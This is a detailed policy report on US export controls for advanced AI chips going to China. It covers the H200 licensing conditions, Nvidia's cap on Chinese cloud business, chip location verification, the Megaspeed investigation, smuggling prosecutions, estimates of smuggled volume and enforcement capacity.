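Seven months later, on 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip directly to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits exclude Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

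The conditions are unusually detailed, and the first limits volume. For each chip, BIS limits the computing power exported to China and Macau to half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia has sold 600,000 H200s for use in America, it may send 300,000 to China, which would then have a third of the two countries' combined total. The count runs from the chip's launch to the date of the application, so the ceiling can't fall when American customers move on to newer chips, and China could keep buying H200s up to that ceiling long after American customers had stopped. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers.

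An independent laboratory, headquartered in the United States and with no financial stake in the deal, must test every shipment before it leaves the country. It may test a sample of its own choosing to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so the testing rule means they must pass through the United States on their way to China. This also gives the US government a convenient point at which to collect its fee. The tests can reliably catch an exporter who ships a more powerful chip than the licence allows, but they don't show who uses it.

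BIS relies on the buyer to screen who uses the chips. The exporter must give BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which have to keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List, including any that would use the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in China or seven other countries, or whose ultimate parent is located there. A Chinese cloud company might therefore have to give American officials the names of nearly everyone who will rent the chips.

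If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. On a literal reading, a developer that rented licensed H200s could not do this without American permission. Many Chinese companies are unlikely to accept that, and BIS is unlikely to be able to enforce it.

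BIS promises to confirm the certifications "routinely", by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But its officers can visit a site in China only with the cooperation of the Chinese commerce ministry, which has little reason to help them check whether a company's customers include the Chinese army. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns that the legal risk falls mainly on the exporter, who signs the certification. A Chinese buyer that misled the exporter would keep the chips, though it could lose future supplies or end up on the Entity List.

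BIS expected about 100 extra licence applications a year and estimated that the additional paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes an application. That seems very little for a form that requires evidence on American supply and foundry capacity and a list of the buyer's customers. BIS seems not to have published how many H200s it has approved or how many have reached China, and American law keeps licence applications confidential. Deliveries also depend on Beijing. Even before the rule took effect, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip, as Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. The licensing policy was still in place in early December, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

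Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Heim and Egan similarly argue that Chinese developers who use American products have less reason to build their own. But the rule reflects that argument only for chips inside China. A Beijing company may get a licence for H200s in its data centre at home, while an application to send the same chips to its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on chips that America can monitor or withdraw, the rule seems to favour the wrong location, because American officials can inspect a site in Malaysia much more easily than one in China.

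### Nvidia's 51 percent rule

By November 2026 Nvidia had apparently set its own limit, telling data-centre operators to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The FT's five sources said that Nvidia had passed on the rule by word of mouth, through its sales staff and regional teams, and that it covered only new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

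Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, instead described the rule as a threshold for revenue from outside China. Under that version, an operator could count payments from a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary as non-Chinese revenue if they came from a Singapore bank account. Even in the FT's version, it is unclear whether operators should measure services by revenue, chip-hours or something else.

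Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators would now have to track the Chinese share of their business, which means working out which of their customers are Chinese. This is a kind of customer check, but the operators would do it themselves, and neither report describes an audit or a penalty. Nvidia could presumably refuse to supply an operator that exceeded the limit. Because it sells the chips operators most want, a hint from a salesman may strongly influence them.

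The rule is a weak security measure. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to a single Chinese developer, enough for a very large training run and more than 60 times the number that would require a licence under BIS's remote-access rule later that month. The operator could also comply by finding more customers elsewhere, without turning away any Chinese ones. The limit would matter most to operators that had built data centres mainly to serve Chinese companies.

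Nvidia's motive is unknown. Washington was pressing it over Chinese access to its chips, and a 49 percent limit would let it show some restraint while its customers kept much of their Chinese business. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was unaware of the report and hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment". The response was mild, perhaps because the rule was unwritten and came from a company.

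### Checking where a chip is

Every check described so far relies at some point on a buyer's word about where the chips are. Location verification would replace that with a measurement. In the simplest version, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go there and back, so

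maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose Nvidia ships chips to Johor, in Malaysia, and tests their location from a server in Singapore. If a chip's reply arrives in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but he can't speed it up. A slow reply proves little, since networks are often slow for innocent reasons.

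The method works only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip, because anyone who copied it could leave a small computer in Johor to respond in the chip's place. Chips also stop responding when they break, sit in storage or run on networks that their owners have cut off from the internet for security. A missing response would therefore be a reason to send an inspector, but not proof that anyone had smuggled the chip.

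A successful check shows that a chip is roughly where the seller sent it. It doesn't show who owns the data centre, who is renting the chip or what they are training. The H100s that the Beijing developer rents in Malaysia would pass because they never move. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, complained about both the diversion of chips to Chinese-owned companies and Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks can help with diversion when the chips cross a border, but not with remote use.

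The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such a mechanism compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether covered chips sent abroad had been illegally diverted. Commerce could choose a location signal, or a periodic inspection or stocktake at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company declarations as an option.

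These options differ a great deal in strength, because a signal measures the chip's location directly, while a declaration again leaves the government relying on the buyer's word. Rehman, who says that she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. That seems right. Owners of smuggled chips have also brought servers in for the day of a visit. Such servers can be borrowed or fake, so an inspector should check serial numbers.

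A seller that exported a covered chip without the required mechanism would break the export regulations and face the usual penalties. Finding a chip in the wrong country would make it much harder for the seller to claim ignorance the next time the same customer ordered, though it would not show who had sent the chip there.

The industry disputes whether the signal is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is not neutral, since he wants the bill to pass,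 but Nvidia had little to gain by exaggerating how easily it could comply. The timing relies on simple physics, and the harder engineering problems are protecting the key and running enough trusted servers near where the chips are supposed to be.

By July 2026 supporters were trying to attach the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott signalled his support on the day of the hearing (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

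On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages that includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on it that week. Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited in the article, said the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

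## Megaspeed: a cloud company under investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. American officials have been investigating it since 2024, mainly over whether it moved chips into China. The case is a useful test of customer checks because Megaspeed was a known customer. Nvidia counted it among its cloud partners, and BIS agents visited the company in person.

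### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). It was an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. In March 2023 it changed its name to Megaspeed, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is also the name of an executive better known as Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's director and managing director from that month until November. Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, then became the sole owner.

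Liang reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and that Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer in South-East Asia. If a chip and its share of the server cost about $40,000, that is roughly 115,000 chips. The Diffusion Rule would have capped all of Malaysia at about 50,000 H100s over three years.

Megaspeed bought many of these chips through an intermediary. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced nearly $2 billion of purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. Tom's Hardware identifies the seller as Aivres Systems, the California arm of the server maker Inspur. Despite the sanctions on Inspur, Aivres could lawfully buy Nvidia's products and resell them under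 the same export rules as anyone else, because it was an American company.

Singapore's company register lists Tan Yong Pong as the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, and Liang reports that Tan's whereabouts are unclear. When the *Straits Times* visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, it found an interior design firm. Having one director and using another business's address is odd for a group that has spent billions of dollars on hardware, though it is common among small holding companies.

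The register would also have misled anyone checking who ran the company. Alice Huang's term as a director ended in November 2023, yet American officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August. Banks must look for whoever has substantial control of a company because of cases like this.

### Legal rentals and alleged smuggling

Much of Megaspeed's known Chinese business was probably legal, because it consisted of renting out chips outside China before the November 2026 rule. Thairath Online names the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of Megaspeed's main clients. American companies did similar business. Oracle had a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, another Chinese technology group, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

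Sending the chips themselves to China without a licence was illegal. According to Rogelberg, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in November 2026 that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix had shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. In a summary that appears beside EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), the chips "reached Chinese companies" through a network linked to Alice Huang. The wording matters because a chip in Malaysia that Alibaba rents has in a sense reached a Chinese company, even if nobody smuggled it.

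The $7.5 billion is also $2.9 billion more than the imports Bloomberg counted. The network may have bought chips through other companies, or the two reports may cover different periods. Nobody has proved the claim in court. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says verifiable evidence does not support the reports about its business.

Investigators also want to know whether Megaspeed is Chinese in practice despite its Singapore registration, according to Crypto News Navigator's account of Bloomberg's reporting. A Chinese founder or client would not settle that question. If Megaspeed or its ultimate parent were headquartered in China, controlled chips shipped to it in Malaysia since November 2023 would have needed a licence, even if they were never moved afterwards. Swiftdata took over the same month this requirement began, which may be a coincidence, but a careful supplier would have asked about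 it.

Alibaba's role makes it harder to distinguish renting from buying. One of its Singapore subsidiaries, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, allegedly to buy Nvidia servers. A customer that pays for servers in advance and has sole use of them is close to owning them, and a sale to an Alibaba company in Malaysia would have needed a licence. The terms of the arrangement therefore matter more than the fact that Alibaba was a client. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted chips subject to American restrictions. That statement addresses the smuggling allegation but not who effectively owned the servers.

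### The investigation so far

Most of the official record comes from a statement that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued jointly on 16 November.

- **2024:** Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion picks up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers make an on-site check and interview Alice Huang.
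- **After the check:** The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce pauses its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to a *New York Times* report that EconoTimes summarises.
- **October 2025:** Senator Tom Cotton asks Commerce to look into the diversion allegations, which it had begun doing the year before.
- **12 November 2026:** Megaspeed says that it has hired an American law firm to review its compliance.
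- **23 November 2026:** BIS files the notice that adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.

Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed as of the day after the filing.

### What the checks could have found

Megaspeed showed at least two of BIS's eleven warning signs. It seems to have received no advanced chips before October 2022, and it rented out compute without being able to confirm that its users were not Chinese. But BIS published the signs only a month before Nvidia stopped selling to the company. For the sales through Aivres, the exporter legally required to look into red flags was Aivres, a subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese company.

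Nvidia has repeatedly said that it found no evidence of diversion, Thairath Online reports. How much weight that deserves depends on whether Nvidia counted chips in the data centres or relied on paperwork. Its sales records could show how many chips it had supplied and, if the server makers passed on the details, who took delivery, but not where the chips went after that.

The "no sell" list also did little to warn other companies. Nvidia still named Megaspeed as a cloud partner in its public directory in November 2026, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). A server maker that looked up Megaspeed there would have found an endorsement from Nvidia, which had stopped selling to it seventeen months earlier.

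The departments did not disclose which premises the agents inspected during the site visit or what they found. Singaporean officers have no authority in Malaysia or Indonesia, so they probably visited the Singapore office, where The New York Times saw only two employees on a weekday in 2025. Agents at an office can question managers and ask for contracts, customer lists and shipping papers, but they can't account for 115,000 chips in two other countries.

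To do that, they would have to take the serial numbers from Nvidia's records and check them against the machines at every data centre, preferably on the same day so that nobody could move servers between sites. Electricity offers a quicker test. At 10 kilowatts for a server with eight chips,

115,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kilowatts ≈ 144 megawatts

before cooling. If Megaspeed's data centres could supply only 80 megawatts to their servers, they could run 64,000 of the chips, and the company would have to explain where the other 51,000 were.

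In late 2025, Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what was running in its known data centres and found that the two did not appear to match, Crypto News Navigator reports. This is the most suggestive public evidence, though there are innocent explanations. Chips can sit in a warehouse for months until a building has power, and Megaspeed may have used data centres that reporters didn't know about.

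The law firm that Megaspeed hired is supposed to inventory all of the company's chips. Megaspeed is paying for the work, and a count in late 2026 can't show where a chip was in 2024. But if the firm shared the serial numbers, investigators could compare them with Nvidia's records and ask about each missing chip. To learn who had been renting the chips and who controlled Megaspeed, investigators would still need the customer contracts and bank records.

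### The listing

The notice, Federal Register document 2026-23999, covers Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, Alibaba's Apex and four companies elsewhere in the region: Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Megaspeed (Thailand) and PT Megaspeed International. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, and the Malaysian trade ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian entries. The mistake is awkward because exporters search the list by name and country.

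BIS said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny points out that BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred. BIS also identified no chips or sites. The interagency committee that decides on listings needs only to judge the risk, and it can act without first giving notice or inviting comment. The listing therefore adds little to the evidence against Megaspeed.

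Since BIS needed so little proof, it could presumably have acted much sooner. The Justice Department's request may explain some of the delay, but the investigation could hardly have been a secret from Megaspeed after agents had interviewed its chief executive. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing "for months", and that "Commerce has the pen". President Trump defended his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as simply careful not to upset China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The *New York Times* reported that Lutnick had told White House officials that export rules against China would intensify the trade war.

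If those accounts are right, fear of escalation had already weakened enforcement. It protected a nominally Singaporean company even though the American government suspected a breach of rules that had been in force for years. According to Faisal, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025.

A scandal then made further delay very difficult. ChinaTechNews.com reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened, and Commerce posted the listing a few hours later. By then, Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would have required Commerce to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days, and BIS had issued its rule on remote access.

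The listing restricts supplies of software and spare parts as well as hardware. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, questioned whether it would block AI chips, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to extend such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. BIS rejected his reading, saying that its existing rules cover advanced chips made abroad. That answer seems sound for the chips that matter most in training large models. It is less clear for weaker chips, which *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) describes as a potential loophole.

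The listing does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has, so its effect depends largely on the countries where the company operates. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although its police are checking whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Malaysia's investment agency will go further and advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026).

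Operators who follow that advice could shut down machines that could keep running under the American listing. Megaspeed would then have a large stock of idle chips and a strong reason to sell them. Investigators would therefore need an accurate inventory before the operators switched anything off.

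## Smuggling cases and the capacity to enforce

On 8 December 2026, two weeks after the Entity List notice, federal prosecutors in New York charged Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, with conspiring to send Nvidia-based servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, but Megaspeed is not a defendant. The case began in March 2026 with three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, and it is the largest by value of the four prosecutions below.

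### Four prosecutions

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Texas, led a businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, to plead guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Over about eight months, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and agreed to cooperate, Covering Katy News reports. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Both pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

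The checks on identity and on declared end use both failed here. Prosecutors allege that the network bought through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else, and claimed the chips were for customers in America or in countries where exports needed no licence. A sale inside the United States requires no export licence, so the seller had less reason to ask questions. More than $50 million reached Hsu and his company by wire from China, so banks with a legal duty to know their customers handled the money. The Justice Department does not mention in its account any bank reporting the transfers.

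The department announced the case on the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. His statement doesn't affect the charges, because the crime is exporting without a licence, but it probably made the prosecutors' warnings about national security less persuasive.

In the Supermicro case, a company in South-East Asia, which prosecutors have not named, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder and board member Wally Liaw, Steven Chang of Supermicro's Taiwan office and the broker Willy Sun with conspiring to violate export law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun pleaded guilty to four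 counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. Supermicro stresses in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant.

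Supermicro knew which company was buying, but prosecutors say the documents falsely named that company as the end user when the servers were going to China. Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, three months after the spring shipments, and a Commerce Department officer inspected it in December. According to the indictment, the conspirators put out non-working copies of the servers both times. Prosecutors brought charges three months after the December inspection.

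Federal agents in California arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small technology company, on 1 October 2026 for allegedly smuggling servers. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) puts their value at more than $300 million, and an FBI official said that Lui had sold them to the Chinese government. He faces three counts, including conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main American export-control law. Prosecutors allege that the servers were shipped through third countries with false paperwork, so the main failure seems to have been in checking the declared destination.

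Singapore's case involves $390 million of transactions (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). It started with an anonymous tip-off (Singapore Law Watch). In February 2025 officers raided more than 20 locations and arrested nine people (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026 prosecutors had brought or announced charges against four people and four companies. They allege that three managers of the Aperia group falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would use the servers. The charges are money laundering and fraud, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Police also froze a house worth about S$55 million (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty to all 11 charges against him (Wiki.sg,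 *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*).

Relying on declared end use failed in the Aperia transactions, but an identity check may also have failed in a related purchase. Police say Li Ming, the fourth defendant, told Supermicro he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life when he actually controlled the company. Banks' checks on beneficial owners are meant to detect this kind of deception.

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same combination of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases. Somebody allegedly lied in each case, but the seller usually had the correct name of the company it was dealing with. A rule that only required sellers to record the buyer's name and registration papers would therefore have stopped few of these sales.

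Suppliers' questions about who would use the servers still had some value, because prosecutors could use the buyers' answers as evidence. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors needed a crime under Singaporean law, and they based the charges on what the buyers had told their suppliers. They might have had no case if Dell had never asked who the users would be.

The cases also raise doubts about leaving the checks to sellers. Liaw was in charge of business development at Supermicro, and prosecutors allege that he and Chang directed the orders that the company's compliance staff were supposed to screen. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that American officials have found gaps in Nvidia's checks as well. But prosecutors have not charged Nvidia or a server maker in any of the four cases. So far they have pursued buyers, brokers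 and a few insiders for lying, which gives little indication of what would happen to a supplier that simply didn't check its customers.

### How many chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked largely from press reports of smuggling deals and had to make assumptions about how much smuggling never becomes public.

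In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened controls that spring. That figure includes only what reporters could trace, and it now looks low, because the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment would account for half of it in about three weeks.

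SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, has published the highest figure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. The firm tracks chip shipments and finds that far more chips leave the factories than turn up in known data centres outside China. Its full model is available only to subscribers, but Nanos and colleagues also make a two-step case from public trade statistics.

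China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan records to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. The gap therefore measures trade through third countries, which is legal for ordinary servers.

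The second step is to divide the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian trade by the number of units. The average is $350,000 to $450,000 per server, even though it includes cheap machines with no AI chips. Only a server full of advanced AI chips costs that much. The average rose sharply in 2026, and Nanos and colleagues estimate that at least $11 billion of that year's trade was in AI chips.

A common unit makes these figures easier to compare. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000 and draws 10 kilowatts, then

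$11 billion ÷ $400,000 = 27,500 servers

27,500 × 10 kilowatts = 275 megawatts

The same conversion gives the last column below. It is rough, because prices and power use vary between chips.

| Estimate | Period | Published figure | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips (median) | 175 megawatts |
| *Financial Times* | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | 25 megawatts |
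| The four prosecutions, if every server went to China | 2023 onwards | About $3.35 billion | 84 megawatts |
| Nanos and colleagues, trade statistics | 2026 | At least $11 billion | 275 megawatts |
| Nanos and colleagues, supply chain | Not stated | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 1,500 megawatts |

Much of the disagreement comes from the periods covered. The think tank's estimate is for a single year, early in the boom in Malaysian data centres, while the 1.5 gigawatts seems to be a running total. If smuggling had continued at 175 megawatts a year from late 2022, it would have reached about 700 megawatts by the end of 2026, and the trade figures suggest that it grew. The two estimates may therefore be within a factor of two of each other, which is fairly close for estimates of an illegal trade.

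The estimates also start from different evidence. Press reports and prosecutions cover only detected smuggling, so estimates based on them tend to be low unless the researcher scales them up. SemiAnalysis treats missing chips as probably smuggled, but as with Megaspeed's chips, some may be in storage or in data centres that SemiAnalysis has not found. At 1.25 kilowatts a chip, 1.5 gigawatts would be 1.2 million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which draw more power.

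The trade statistics have errors in both directions. Some of the $11 billion may be legal, because BIS has been willing to license H200s for China since January 2026, and Chinese customs would record a Taiwanese-made H200 server as coming from Taiwan whatever its route. But the figures miss anything that smugglers declare as ordinary computer parts, as prosecutors say happened in Operation Gatekeeper. They also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

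Nanos and colleagues believe that re-export from the United States is the largest source, though the public figures don't establish this. Some support comes from a CBS News investigation, which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in America had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

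The public evidence seems to rule out the low end of the think tank's range, at least for 2025 and 2026. One alleged scheme moved more than 10,000 chips in three weeks. The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is plausible, but trade statistics show only about a fifth of that amount, and the rest depends on a model that outsiders have to pay to examine.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2024, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. That money covers licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every controlled civilian product, including machine tools and aircraft parts. The servers that allegedly went to China in those three weeks of 2025 were worth more than twice that budget. The government's 25 percent fee on $1 billion of licensed H200 sales would also exceed the agency's annual budget.

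About a dozen BIS officers work abroad. According to Grunewald and Fist, one of them was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australasia in 2025, when the region was buying billions of dollars of AI chips. In recent years, BIS has carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks annually, in which an officer visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. These checks cover all types of goods and require the host country's cooperation.

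Counting servers would not take many people. The $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case comes to about 6,250 machines at $400,000 each. If an inspector can check 200 serial numbers a day, two inspectors would need about three weeks. They should also ask to see a random sample of the machines running, which would immediately expose any non-working copies in the sample. Investigators who can work out which warehouse to visit are probably scarcer, but the tip-off that started the Singapore case suggests that insiders can supply such leads with little investigative effort.

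The time from a lead to a penalty varies widely. In Operation Gatekeeper, Hsu pleaded guilty five months after his last shipments. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began in October 2023, and the first guilty plea came three years later. Singapore's investigators made arrests 15 months after the first alleged lie and took another 16 months to bring most of the charges.

Cases against established companies can take longer still. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. A fine ten years after the first sale may deter other software companies, but it comes too late to stop the university from designing chips with the software. AI chips lose much of their value in about five years, so a smuggled chip can do most of its useful work before a court reaches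 a verdict.

### What partner states enforce

Singapore has shown that it will act. Its police investigated 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), and prosecuted companies as well as their managers. But fraud is a weak legal basis for stopping these shipments, because a buyer that told its supplier the truth, or was never asked, could send the same servers to the same place without committing it. Singapore's interest also differs slightly from Washington's, since its police talk in their statements about protecting the country's reputation as a business centre and don't mention China's access to compute.

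Malaysia moved closer to American policy in July 2025, when its trade ministry began to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, for the export or transit of American AI chips. This gives Malaysian officials a domestic offence to prosecute. But the requirement relies on exporters to come forward, and it appears from the trade figures to have had little effect, because the average price of the servers rose in 2026. Customs officers can find the same $400,000 servers that researchers can find in published statistics, because those statistics come from customs declarations. Either Malaysia is granting permits for the servers, or officials are not checking the declarations closely.

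Taiwan has in one respect gone further than either, indicting nine people in August 2026 over documents allegedly forged to hide exports of AI servers to China (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). They reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees. Since Nvidia's chips and many of the servers come from Taiwan, officials there can reach the people who process the orders, while American prosecutors have to wait for a fugitive to travel.

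### What identity checks achieve in banking

Banking offers better evidence on identity checks than the chip trade does, because governments have required them for decades and researchers have tested them. The best-known test, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014) by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, covered firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to establish who is behind a new company. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly, and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Almost half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper proof of identity, and 22 percent asked for none.

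Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules better than firms in the United States and other rich countries. The havens had faced years of foreign pressure to reform, including visits from outside assessors to check whether they had, while American firms had faced much less scrutiny. The written rules were similar, so the difference probably comes from whether anyone checked compliance.

Large banks have failed in the same way. American prosecutors found that TD Bank had left 92 percent of its transactions by volume unmonitored for more than six years, even though it had a compliance department throughout. One group of launderers moved more than $400 million through its accounts, often by depositing large amounts of cash in person. The bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

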